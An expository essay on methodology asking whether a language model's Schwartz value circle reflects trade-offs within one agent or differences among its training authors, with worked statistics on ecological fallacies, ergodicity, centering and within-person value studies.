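# Whether a language model's value structure belongs to one agent or to the many authors it learned from

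## Schwartz's value circle and how it is measured

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a theory that arranges ten broad human values in a circle, where adjacent values are compatible and opposite values conflict. Researchers have found roughly this pattern in survey answers from dozens of countries, and in recent years they have given the same surveys to language models. If a model's answers also form the circle, they could reflect values of its own or those of the many authors it learned from.

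The model may weigh values against each other as one person does, giving up some of one to get more of another. Or it may have learned how values vary among the many people who wrote its training text. The pattern might even come from word meanings alone, since "obedience" and "independence" are near-opposites and a program that has learned English well will keep them apart. Any of these could put Schwartz's ten values in about the same places. But predicting what a model will do when a user's safety conflicts with the user's freedom requires knowing how that model trades one for the other, and facts about the people it learned from or its vocabulary help much less.

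### The ten values and their oppositions

Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations and is a guiding principle in someone's life. Obedience, for example, can matter at school, at work and at home, so it is broader than an opinion on one topic. He derives the ten values from three problems every human group has to solve: meeting its members' biological needs, coordinating what they do, and surviving as a group. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so the first and last rows are neighbours.

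| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
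| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

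The circle is a continuum that can be divided into however many values are convenient. Schwartz's refined theory, as described in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021), has nineteen. It splits six of the original ten into narrower values (power, for instance, becomes power over resources and power over people) and adds two more, humility and face, which lie on the borders between groups.

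Schwartz organises the circle around two oppositions, placing openness to change across from conservation and self-enhancement across from self-transcendence. Two values conflict if pursuing one "precludes or inhibits pursuing the other", and they are compatible if a person can serve both in the same action. A person who chases personal success will often neglect people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. The same ambition tends to bring authority over others, so achievement and power sit side by side. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) gives churchgoing as one example, since it may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Schwartz (2022) claims that people everywhere feel the conflicts between openness and conservation and between self-enhancement and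 self-transcendence.

These conflicts are part of the value structure, meaning how the values relate to each other. The structure is separate from a respondent's value profile, which is how important each value is to them. A monk and a stockbroker can have very different profiles even though power conflicts with universalism for both of them. Much of the published work on language models is about profiles. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), researchers apply Schwartz's value theory to these models more widely than any other, and the models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security over power and achievement. A model could have this profile with any value structure, or without one.

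### From answers to a map

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures people's values indirectly. Respondents read short descriptions of other people and answer the question "How much like you is this person?" by ticking one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One description begins "It is important to him to be rich." Someone who ticks "very much like me" for this description scores high on power.

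The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version of the questionnaire. The revised version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values. In an older instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents pick out their most and least important values from a list of abstract terms such as "equality" before they rate the rest. The PVQ drops that step, so a respondent can tick "very much like me" for every item without having to choose between values.

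GESIS, a German institute that documents social-science scales, recommends numbering the answers from 1 for "not like me at all" to 6 for "very much like me". A value's raw score is the average of the answers to its items. In the 21-item version, power has two items, one about being rich and one about being in charge. A respondent who gives a 5 to the first and a 3 to the second has a raw power score of 4.

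Some respondents say nearly every portrait is like them and others say hardly any are, so researchers usually center the scores by subtracting each respondent's average over all items from each of their value scores. If our respondent averages 4.5 over the 21 items, her centered power score is −0.5, which means power matters less to her than her values do on average. A second respondent with the same raw power score of 4 but an overall average of 3.2 gets +0.8. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how users judge a chatbot's reading of their values, centers scores from the 57-item form in the same way.

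Now put all the respondents in one table, with a row for each person and a column for each value. The correlation between two columns, say power (*a*) and universalism (*b*), is

$$r_{ab} = \frac{\sum_{p}(x_{pa}-\bar{x}_a)(x_{pb}-\bar{x}_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_{p}(x_{pa}-\bar{x}_a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{p}(x_{pb}-\bar{x}_b)^2}}$$

where $x_{pa}$ is person *p*'s score on power and $\bar{x}_a$ is the average power score of the whole sample. The result runs from −1 to 1. Ten values give 45 such correlations, and 21 separate items give 210. In a sample of Israeli students who filled in both the PVQ and the older survey, Schwartz found that power on the first correlated at 0.39 with achievement on the second and at −0.43 with universalism, after a correction for each student's average rating.

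Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns the correlations into a map. It places one point per item (or per value) on a flat surface and moves the points until the distances between them match the correlations as well as possible, with strongly correlated items close together and weakly or negatively correlated ones far apart. The common ordinal version uses only the ranking of the correlations, so the pair with the highest correlation should end up closest, the next pair second closest, and so on. The remaining misfit is called stress. Researchers often run MDS on raw scores even when they center the scores for everything else. Borg and Bardi note that Schwartz recommends this, possibly because centering makes little difference to the map, although it does change the correlations.

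Reading the map takes some judgement. Schwartz draws boundaries around the items that belong to each value and checks whether the regions follow the predicted order. He counts how many swaps of neighbouring regions are needed to restore that order. Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 ways, and he calculates that an arrangement needing fewer than five swaps is closer to the theory than expected by chance (p < 0.01).

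### How well people fit the circle

The circle does well by this standard. Schwartz reports that analyses of the older survey in 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 people, distinguished the ten values, and that the predicted structure appeared across these countries. The newer questionnaires separate the values more cleanly. Schwartz found all ten as distinct regions in 80% of PVQ-RR samples and all nineteen in 65%, whereas the older survey separated all ten in only 30% of samples. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

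A stricter test by Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, gave a more mixed result. They sorted 318 correlation matrices, covering 251,239 people, into eight clusters of similar matrices and fitted a mathematical model of a circle to each. The model fitted three of the eight clusters well, and those three matched Schwartz's order adequately. This is compatible with Schwartz's finding, because his swap count tolerates much more local disorder than their model does. They also cite earlier work showing that MDS is biased toward producing circles. For language models, this bias matters more than the disagreement, because a circular map alone is weak evidence and one has to check the underlying correlations.

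Steinmetz and colleagues point out that a circular pattern only requires correlations to fall as one moves away from a value and to rise again past the far side, so opposite values may correlate negatively, positively or not at all. Researchers nevertheless often describe the theory as requiring negative correlations between opposite values, and *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) treats these as central to it.

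### Many respondents, one explanation

The correlation formula sums over people, and each term compares one person with the sample average. A correlation of −0.43 between power and universalism therefore means that students who cared more than average about power tended to care less than average about universalism. The correlation doesn't show what a student did when she had to choose between the two, or whether her concern for universalism dropped when she became more ambitious.

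*Basic Human Values*, however, derives the circle from "the conflicts people experience when they act on their values", which occur within a single person's life. It is reasonable to guess that these conflicts also affect how people differ from one another, but the guess needs separate evidence from studies that follow individuals. The gap between conflicts within a person and differences between people is easy to overlook with human respondents, because every row of the table belongs to someone whose values can conflict.

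### Comparing two maps

To claim that a model's circle resembles the human one, researchers have to lay one map over another. MDS fixes only the distances between points, so the same solution may come out turned, mirrored or enlarged, with power at the top of one map and at the lower left of the next. Procrustes rotation removes these accidents. Call the points of the human map $x_i$ and the matching points of the model's map $y_i$. The method looks for the rotation or reflection $R$, the scale factor $s$ and the shift $t$ that make

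$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - (s\,R\,y_i + t)\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. None of these moves alters the shape of the model's map. Whatever distance remains between matched points is real disagreement, and researchers usually report it as a single figure, such as the correlation between the two sets of coordinates after the fit.

With only ten points on a flat surface, the method can find fairly good matches even between unrelated maps, so a high score means little without a comparison to scores from scrambled maps. The method also compares only the maps' shapes, so two maps can match almost perfectly even if one comes from a thousand people and the other from a thousand outputs of one program.

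### What kind of respondent a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It writes by drawing one of these, adding it to the text and repeating. Because the draw is usually random, the same question can get different answers. While processing text, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can read and alter. Some networks only turn a sentence into one such list, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

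Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network until it predicts text well across a vast collection by many authors, including sermons, court rulings, adverts and teenagers' forum posts. To predict well, the network must continue a sermon as a preacher would and a forum post as a teenager would, and the preacher and the teenager may have quite different values. Developers then train the network on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better, which turns it into an assistant that by default writes as one helpful character.

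A model can still write as other people. A persona is the kind of speaker it writes as in a given context, and one line in the prompt (the text a user or researcher supplies) is often enough to change it, such as "Answer as a retired farmer." A researcher can create a simulated population by prompting the model to answer as a few hundred different people and analysing the answers as if they were a survey sample.

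A completed questionnaire yields one row of scores, and computing a correlation takes more than one row. In human research, the other rows come from other people. For a model, the researcher has to choose whether they come from repeated runs of one prompt, different prompts, different personas, or different models. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) gave the 57-item questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, and ran it 300 times on each model in total, using five kinds of prompt. Half the runs used the male wording of the questionnaire and half the female. All the rows for GPT-4 came from the same network, and whether they count as one respondent or 300 depends on what changed between runs.

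## Correlations across people and trade-offs within one person

The same two variables can correlate positively across people but negatively across countries, or across the days of one person's life. The mismatch between how people differ from each other and what conflicts within one person is an example of this more general problem.

### Birthplace and literacy in the 1930 census

The classic case is William Robinson's 1950 sociology paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which examined foreign birth and illiteracy in the 1930 US census. Across 97 million people aged ten or over, the correlation between the two was 0.118. About 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3% of the native-born. Robinson then correlated the percentage of each state's people who were foreign-born with the percentage who were illiterate. Across the 48 states, the correlation was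 −0.526, and across nine large regions it was −0.619.

All three figures are correct. Immigrants were illiterate more often than natives, but they tended to live in states where few people were illiterate. A state's two percentages show how many immigrants and how many illiterate people it had, but not how many people were both. The correlation across individuals depends on that overlap.

Concluding from the −0.526 that immigrants read better than natives would be an ecological fallacy, which means inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among groups. Robinson wrote only of "ecological correlations", and *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) traces the idea back at least to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939. Robinson criticized well-known studies of crime, voting and birth rates that had used correlations across districts because they had no data on individuals.

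The error can matter even when the sign stays the same. In Robinson's data, being Black and being illiterate correlated at 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across regions. The regional figure has the right sign but overstates the individual correlation nearly fivefold. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, concludes from Robinson's work that group data can estimate individual associations only in very rare situations.

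Individual-level data can mislead too. In *Revisiting Robinson* (2009), Subramanian, Jones and colleagues reanalysed the 1930 illiteracy figures with a multilevel model, which estimates differences between people and between places together. They warn of an "individualistic" fallacy alongside the ecological one. According to Harvard Medical School's account of the study, correlations across individuals are not enough to explain what happens to individuals, because people live in contexts that affect them. An immigrant's chance of learning to read may have depended on the state they lived in as well as on being an immigrant. The same caution applies to a trade-off observed in one person, or one model, in one setting.

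### From many people to one

Robinson's data counted each person once. A person's birthplace never changes, so it makes no sense to ask how his two variables move together within one person. A person's values can change from week to week, so we can ask how two of them move together. That within-person correlation can differ from the correlation across people, just as Robinson's correlation across people differed from the one across states.

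*Ecological fallacy* (Hamaker and Hoekstra, 2025) discusses the usual example, typing, in detail. People who type fast make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice, but any one person makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Advising a poor typist to type faster because fast typists make fewer mistakes would therefore lead her to make more.

The condition that would justify such advice is called ergodicity, a term from thermodynamics. A process is ergodic if measuring many people once gives the same averages, variances and correlations as measuring one person many times. According to Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, the process has to be stationary, meaning its statistics stay the same over time, and homogeneous, meaning everyone has the same statistics.

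Homogeneity requires more than an effect that is the same in everyone. In a hypothetical example from Hamaker and Schuurman, a drink makes everyone less anxious by the same amount, but people who drink more are also more anxious in general. The process still isn't ergodic, because people differ in their usual drinking and usual anxiety. A survey on a single evening would show that drinkers are more anxious.

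The psychologist Peter Molenaar brought this idea into psychology. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell argue that analyses of differences between people apply to an individual only when the process meets these conditions, which is rare. Their point is a mathematical one about what researchers may assume, and how far the two kinds of correlation differ in practice has to be measured.

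Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared correlations across people with correlations within one person. They used six datasets, most of them on moods, with dozens to hundreds of measurements per person. For nine pairs of variables, they computed one correlation for each person across occasions and one for each occasion across people. The two sets of correlations had similar averages for four of the pairs but not for the other five. For example, depressed mood and worry correlated at 0.71 across people but at only 0.40 within the average person.

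Fear and avoidance correlated at 0.46 across people. Within individuals the correlation averaged 0.23, but it varied a good deal from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.23. For a few people it was negative, and *Person, Population, Mechanism* notes that they seemed more likely to approach a situation when it frightened them.

Fisher and colleagues emphasise that correlations varied nearly three times as much from person to person as from one group dataset to the next. This ratio probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because every group dataset contained the same people on a different occasion, so the group correlations were bound to be similar. But the variation among individuals does look real, since chance alone would give a standard deviation of less than 0.1 with about 130 reports per person.

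Adolf and Fried reply in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that the two levels can agree once a researcher has controlled for the ways people differ. In the drinking example, subtracting each person's usual drinking and usual anxiety is enough to show the calming effect of a drink, no matter whose data is used. Random assignment can also show this effect, but for the average person. Both methods require more than a single survey that each respondent answers once.

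Researchers studying language models make this inference from many persons to one when they use a table in which each row comes from a different persona or prompt to infer how a single agent trades security against freedom. The term "ecological fallacy" fits this mistake only loosely, because the rows are not group averages. Hamaker and Hoekstra do use that term, but Speelman, Parker and colleagues prefer "ergodic fallacy" in *Most Psychological Researchers Assume Their Samples Are Ergodic*, and *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* uses "the group-to-person generalizability problem".

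For a model, repeated runs take the place of occasions in a person's life. Stationarity is easy to satisfy because the network's weights are fixed between runs. Homogeneity is harder to satisfy because a model may trade values off differently when writing as a preacher than when writing as a teenager, and the assistant that users normally talk to may resemble neither.

### Splitting a covariance in two

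The arithmetic behind all these cases is the law of total covariance. A covariance is a correlation before division by the two standard deviations, so it has the same sign. Let $X$ and $Y$ be ratings of two values and let $P$ be the person who gives them. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y\mid P)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid P],\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid P]\big)$$

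The first term on the right is the covariance within each person, averaged over people. The second is the covariance between people's averages. The two terms can vary independently, so they can have opposite signs. When they do, the total has the sign of the term with the larger magnitude.

Suppose Anna and Ben each rate power and universalism on three occasions.

| | Occasion 1 | Occasion 2 | Occasion 3 | Average |
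|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (power, universalism) | 7, 1 | 8, 2 | 9, 3 | 8, 2 |
| Ben (power, universalism) | 1, 7 | 2, 8 | 3, 9 | 2, 8 |

Whenever Anna's rating of power goes up by one, so does her rating of universalism, and the same is true of Ben. Within each person, the correlation is +1 and the covariance is 2/3. But each person averages 3 points above the overall mean of 5 on one value and 3 points below it on the other, so the covariance between persons is −9. The total covariance is 2/3 − 9 = −8.33. Each value has a variance of 2/3 + 9 = 9.67, so the correlation across all the ratings is −8.33/9.67, or about −0.86.

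Neither Anna nor Ben traded power for universalism, or universalism for power, on any occasion. But a researcher who received the six pairs of numbers without the names would conclude that the two values conflict.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose Carla gives the ratings (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), and Dan gives (7,9), (8,8) and (9,7). Both trade power for universalism point for point, so the correlation within each person is −1. Pooled, the six pairs correlate at +0.86, because all of Dan's ratings are higher than Carla's. A positive correlation across people can therefore occur even when every one of them trades one value for the other. *What ergodicity means for you* uses simulations to illustrate that correlations across people and within one person are independent.

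Simpson's paradox occurs when a relation in combined data weakens, disappears or reverses once one separates the subgroups. It is a pattern in data, unlike the ecological fallacy, which is a mistake in interpreting data. The subgroups can be of any kind, including hospitals or prompts. If a researcher runs each of fifty prompts twenty times, a correlation across all thousand answers mixes differences between prompts with variation among runs of the same prompt.

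The mixture has known proportions. Robinson published an equivalent equation for people living in areas, and with persons in place of areas it rearranges to

$$r=\eta_X\,\eta_Y\,r_b+\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w$$

where $r$ is the pooled correlation, $r_b$ is the correlation between people's averages, $r_w$ is the typical correlation within a person, and $\eta_X^2$ is the share of the variance in $X$ that lies between people. For Anna and Ben this share is 27/29, or 93%, for both values. The pooled figure is therefore 0.93 × (−1) + 0.07 × (+1) = −0.86. The more stable people's values are over time, the less a pooled correlation reveals about what goes on inside anyone.

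Asking everyone only once doesn't avoid this problem. Each respondent answers on a particular day, so a large one-off survey estimates the total covariance and can't separate the between-person term from the within-person term. Values are thought to be fairly stable, so the between-person term is presumably the larger one in most surveys of values.

The conflicts in Schwartz's theory belong to the within-person term, and deriving a correlation across people from them requires a further assumption. One possible assumption is that people who repeatedly face the same conflict eventually settle it one way, and that these choices become lasting priorities. Then some people would end up high on power and low on universalism, and others the opposite. But the theory doesn't specify how fixed these priorities should become, or what should happen from week to week afterwards. *Integrating Intra and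 Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* recommends stating theories formally so that one can derive which patterns to expect at each level.

### What centering does to the correlations

Dan rates everything highly. Researchers try to remove this kind of habit by centering ratings on each respondent's own average, but centering produces negative correlations by itself.

To see why, let $c_1,\dots,c_k$ be a respondent's centered scores on $k$ values. By construction they add up to zero. A sum that is zero for every respondent has no variance, and the variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus the sum of all the covariances:

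$$0=\sum_{i}\operatorname{Var}(c_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(c_i,c_j)$$

If every centered score has variance $\sigma^2$, the first sum is $k\sigma^2$, so the $k(k-1)$ covariances have to add up to $-k\sigma^2$. Dividing by their number and by $\sigma^2$ gives an average correlation of

$$\bar r=-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

That is −0.11 for ten values, −0.33 for four and −1 for two. Real data only approximate these figures, because variances differ and researchers usually center each person's scores on their mean across all questionnaire items, with more items for some values than for others.

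With only two values, centering has an extreme effect. If we center Anna's ratings on each occasion, she gets (3, −3) all three times, so her two ratings no longer rise together. Across Anna and Ben, the two values now correlate at exactly −1, as they would for any two people with different centered scores.

The effect is much milder with ten values. Even so, respondents who ticked boxes at random, or a language model that produced random numbers, would show correlations of around −0.11 between every pair of the ten values after centering, including opposites. A negative correlation between opposite values is therefore informative only if it is clearly more negative than this baseline.

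Centering differs from the subtraction in the drinking example, though the two are easy to confuse. In that example, the researcher subtracts a person's usual level of each variable over time, which leaves change within the person. Centering subtracts the person's average over all values on one occasion. Stable differences between people remain, so centering doesn't turn a between-person correlation into a within-person one.

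Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared raw and centered ratings in six samples to see how much centering changes real data. In the raw ratings, nearly all the correlations between values were positive. Among 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, 44 of the 45 correlations between the ten values were positive, and the other was −0.04. Among 327 British psychology students, all 45 were positive. The most negative correlation in any sample's raw ratings was −0.33, among 75 students in Iran.

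The circle appeared in both the raw and the centered ratings, because MDS uses only the ranking of the correlations. Centering improved the fit, as Borg and Bardi report in their abstract, but only when the program forced the values onto a perfect circle. When the program could place the points freely, the raw ratings fitted slightly better in all six samples. A well-formed value circle can therefore come from data in which hardly any pairs of values correlate negatively.

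Whether to center ratings by subtracting each person's average depends partly on what a high average means. It may only reflect a habit of agreeing, but Borg and Bardi suspect that it also reflects how much people let values guide them at all. They found that Europeans with higher average ratings more often felt they had a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22). Centering can also change the sign of a result. The correlation between the importance of security and a sense of direction was 0.07 in the raw ratings and −0.08 after centering.

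Schwartz argues that researchers should center scores to measure the relative importance of values, because behaviour depends on the trade-offs between them. Centering is reasonable for predicting what people do. It works less well for finding out whether they make trade-offs at all, because a centered score can rise only if another falls.

### The same values in different populations

For human values, it is fairly safe to infer the structure across individuals from the structure across countries. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010), in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, used answers to the Schwartz Value Survey from two datasets, covering 53 and 66 countries. They made MDS maps from correlations across individuals and from correlations across countries, then aligned the maps with a form of Procrustes rotation. The two kinds of map were substantially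 similar, but not quite similar enough to count as the same structure. Some of the remaining difference came from the small number of countries, and some came from particular survey items that fell in different places on the two kinds of map.

So values don't behave like birthplace and literacy, a finding nobody could have assumed beforehand. But both kinds of map come from differences between respondents or between countries, so their agreement doesn't show what happens within one person.

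Correlations across people also depend on which people are sampled. In *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018) examined the four higher-order groups of values in 376 samples from 104 countries, with 466,047 respondents in total. They centered the ratings, computed the correlations within each sample, and then averaged them across samples. The last column below subtracts the −0.33 correlation that centering alone would produce with four values.

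| Pair | Place on the circle | Average correlation | Difference from −0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change and conservation | Opposite | −0.73 | −0.40 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | Opposite | −0.56 | −0.23 |
| Openness to change and self-transcendence | Neighbours | −0.41 | −0.08 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | Neighbours | −0.41 | −0.08 |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Neighbours | 0.09 | 0.42 |
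| Conservation and self-transcendence | Neighbours | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The six averages have a mean of −0.32, almost exactly what centering imposes. Rudnev and colleagues conclude that openness and self-transcendence are incongruent, but their correlation of −0.41 is close to what centering would produce among four unrelated values. In the uncentered data, almost all the correlations were positive, even between opposites. The six pairs ranked in much the same order with or without centering, though, and the two pairs of opposites have the lowest correlations in the table, as the theory predicts.

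Opposite values correlated negatively in all 376 samples, although the strength varied, from −0.26 to −0.76 for self-transcendence and self-enhancement. Some pairs of neighbouring values correlated positively in some samples and negatively in others. Conservation and self-transcendence correlated at 0.55 in one sample and at −0.45 in another, and the correlation between openness and self-enhancement ranged from 0.60 to −0.36. In the 2012 European data alone, conservation and self-transcendence correlated positively in 20 countries and not in the other 9.

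National income alone explained up to 40% of these differences between samples, depending on the pair. In richer countries, the correlations between neighbours tend to be closer to zero. This pattern also appeared in the uncentered data, so centering isn't responsible for it. People in different countries may also understand the questions differently, but Rudnev and colleagues think it implausible that this would produce the same pattern with three different questionnaires.

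The link with income may arise because countries differ in their mix of people. Rudnev and colleagues describe earlier work by two of them and Peter Schmidt that sorted Europeans into five types by value profile. People in four of the types, about 80% of respondents, tended to rate either self-transcendence and conservation highly or openness and self-enhancement highly. The fifth type, the remaining 20%, rated both openness and self-transcendence highly. This type was more common in richer countries, and some poorer countries had no respondents who belonged to it.

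Such a group can change the correlation between two values without any change in the people outside it. Suppose everyone scores either +1 or −1 on openness and on self-transcendence. If half of a country's people are high on the first and low on the second, and the other half are the opposite, the correlation is −1. If 20% are instead high on both, and the rest are divided equally between the two original types, the correlation rises to −0.67. A researcher who builds a simulated population out of personas chooses this mix, and can move the correlations in the same way without changing the model.

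## Evidence that the oppositions hold within individual people

Psychologists have used three methods to look for the conflicts in Schwartz's theory within individual people. Some check whether a person rates neighbouring values alike and opposite values differently on a single questionnaire. Others give people the same questionnaire months or years apart, to see whether a value becomes less important to someone when its opposite becomes more important. A third group questions people on their phones throughout the day to track their values from one activity to the next.

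Researchers call all three kinds of result "within-person", but someone can show one pattern without the others. Anna, in the earlier example, rated power six points above universalism on every occasion, so her two ratings rose and fell together, even though her profile looks like that of someone who has settled a conflict in favour of power.

### The shape of one profile

If the theory is right, a person's ratings should fall gradually on both sides of her favourite value and be lowest opposite it on the circle. Gollan and Witte turned this prediction into a measure in 2014. *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2017) explains the method and applies it to 329 Australian children aged 5 to 12.

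The method starts with ten ideal profiles, one for each value. The favourite value scores 1, its opposite scores −1, and the rest lie on a sine curve between them. If the values are evenly spaced and we number them 1 to 10 around the circle, then in the profile that peaks at value $k$, value $j$ scores

$$s_{jk}=\cos\big(36^\circ\,(j-k)\big)$$

In the ideal pattern, someone who puts benevolence first would score 1 on benevolence, 0.81 on its neighbours universalism and tradition, 0.31 on self-direction and conformity, and so on down to −1 on achievement.

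The researcher then ranks the person's real scores and correlates the ranking with each ideal profile. The highest of the ten correlations shows which profile is closest to hers, and its size measures how coherent her values are. By Gollan and Witte's rule of thumb, the circle represents a person poorly if her highest correlation is below 0.50.

In *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood*, Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch (2022) report that the gap between a person's ratings of two values grew steadily with the distance between those values on the circle in their sample of adults. Collins and colleagues concluded that the circle was visible in individual children too.

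The 0.50 cutoff is easy to pass, however, because the method keeps the best of ten attempts. Suppose a respondent's ten ratings are independent random numbers from a normal distribution. After centering, they amount to a random direction in nine dimensions, and the sine curves occupy only two of the nine. The probability that the correlation with the closest possible curve exceeds $r$ is

$$(1-r^2)^{7/2}$$

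which is 0.37 for $r = 0.50$. Having only ten curves to choose from lowers it to about 0.35, and using ranks makes little difference. Roughly a third of respondents would therefore pass by answering at random. At a cutoff of 0.80, fewer than 3% would.

A respondent can also count as coherent by giving the usual answers. On average, the children in Collins and colleagues' sample put benevolence at or near the top and power at the bottom. Combining their average scores into the ten values gives a profile that correlates at roughly 0.6 with the ideal profile for benevolence. A child who answered as children generally do would therefore count as coherent, even if she had never had to choose between helping a friend and getting her own way.

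### People and values on one map

Fitting a sine curve assumes Schwartz's order of the values. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* (Borg, Bardi and Schwartz, 2017) estimates the order from the data, using a method called unfolding. Unfolding puts every value and every person on one map as points, then moves the points until each person is as close as possible to the values they rate highly and far from those they rate low. It uses each person's own ratings rather than the correlations between values that ordinary MDS uses.

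Borg, Bardi and Schwartz analysed answers to three different questionnaires from five samples, including a representative British sample, a general sample of Americans, and students in Britain and Iran. In every sample the values formed a clear circle, largely in the predicted order, and this map represented most individuals well. They conclude that the circle exists within individuals.

But everyone shares the same map, so it isn't obvious how much it can reveal about any one of them. Suppose the values lie on a perfect circle of radius $R$, with value $j$ at angle $\theta_j$, and person $p$ is at distance $r_p$ from the centre in direction $\varphi_p$. The squared distance between them is

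$$d_{pj}^2=R^2+r_p^2-2Rr_p\cos(\theta_j-\varphi_p)$$

For a given person, only the cosine differs from value to value, so ranking the values by how close they are to her gives the same order as ranking them by their height on a sine curve that peaks in her direction. If the map is a perfect circle, everyone on it should have a sine-shaped profile. Unfolding and Gollan and Witte's method therefore test nearly the same thing.

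The same map predicts the correlations across people. If ratings follow the cosine and people are spread evenly in all directions, two values correlate at the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.81 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. Real ratings contain noise, so the correlations are weaker. The circle within profiles and the circle across people are closely related patterns in one table of answers, so finding both is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

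Unfolding does show how well each person fits the map. The program positions the value points using everybody's answers, then has to reproduce each person's ten ratings from only two coordinates. No point on the map fits someone who rates achievement and benevolence highest and the values between them lowest. Most people in the five samples did fit, so such profiles must be uncommon. This is evidence about which combinations of values people hold, but one profile per person can't show how anyone's values change together.

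Studies of children show more clearly how much the fit varies between individuals. Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch unfolded the answers of 4,615 children in 12 countries. The map's overall misfit, called stress, was 0.263, compared with an average of 0.336 when they randomly shuffled the ratings. Passing this test is necessary but not very demanding. If all the children had given identical answers, the map would have fitted perfectly whatever those answers were, because the program could put every child at one point and place each value at the right distance from it.

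They also calculated a misfit coefficient for each child. A child who rates achievement highly and power very low will have a high coefficient if the two values are close together on the map. The children's values were most coherent at ages 9 to 10 and less so before and after. Differences between countries accounted for only 3.3% of the variation in misfit, so nearly all of it was between children in the same country. Some people's values fit the circle much better than others', even when the circle describes their population well.

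### Change over months and years

Repeated questionnaires come closer to capturing the conflicts in the theory. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) surveyed four groups of people twice. They subtracted each person's first score on each value from the second and examined how changes in different values were related.

| Participants | Time between surveys | Departures from the predicted order of changes |
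|---|---|---|
| 811 school students in Germany and neighbouring countries | 9 months | Universalism and benevolence swapped; achievement and power swapped |
| 129 students at the University of Kent | About a year | Universalism and benevolence swapped; achievement near the middle |
| 119 students at the University of Kent | 3 months | Universalism and benevolence swapped; stimulation near tradition and conformity |
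| 135 Australian adults | About 2 years | Hedonism swapped with achievement and power; the social part of universalism near security |

Otherwise, when a person came to care more about one value, its neighbours on the circle tended to gain a little importance and its opposites tended to lose importance. Bardi and colleagues also fitted a map for each group with the values confined to the regions the theory assigns them. In three groups this barely worsened the fit. Among the school students, for example, stress rose from 0.068 to 0.074. The exception was the group surveyed after three months, where stress rose from 0.15 to 0.23.

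The calculation still runs across participants, since each contributes one change per value. But subtracting the first score from the second removes whatever is stable about a person, including a lifelong preference for power over universalism. With two surveys, the correlation between changes equals the pooled within-person correlation, apart from any shift the whole sample shares. It describes a typical participant, but a correlation for a single participant would be meaningless because two points always lie on a straight line.

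The negative signs are weaker evidence than the order of the values. In the first three groups, Bardi and colleagues centered the scores, so gains on some values had to come with losses on others. They reply that the losses did not have to be on the opposite values. This is a good reply, and it also applies to the Australian study, where participants repeatedly chose the most and least important of six values and could raise one only by lowering others.

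Even so, the circle's two main dimensions accounted for only 33% to 36% of the variation in how people's values changed. Some of the rest must be measurement error, since a change score contains the errors of both surveys. But some departures from the theory look systematic. Changes in universalism tended to correlate negatively with changes in self-direction, its neighbour on the circle. Bardi and colleagues suggest that people who start to care more about equality or the environment first notice the inconvenience to themselves, and that what the two values share takes longer to have an effect.

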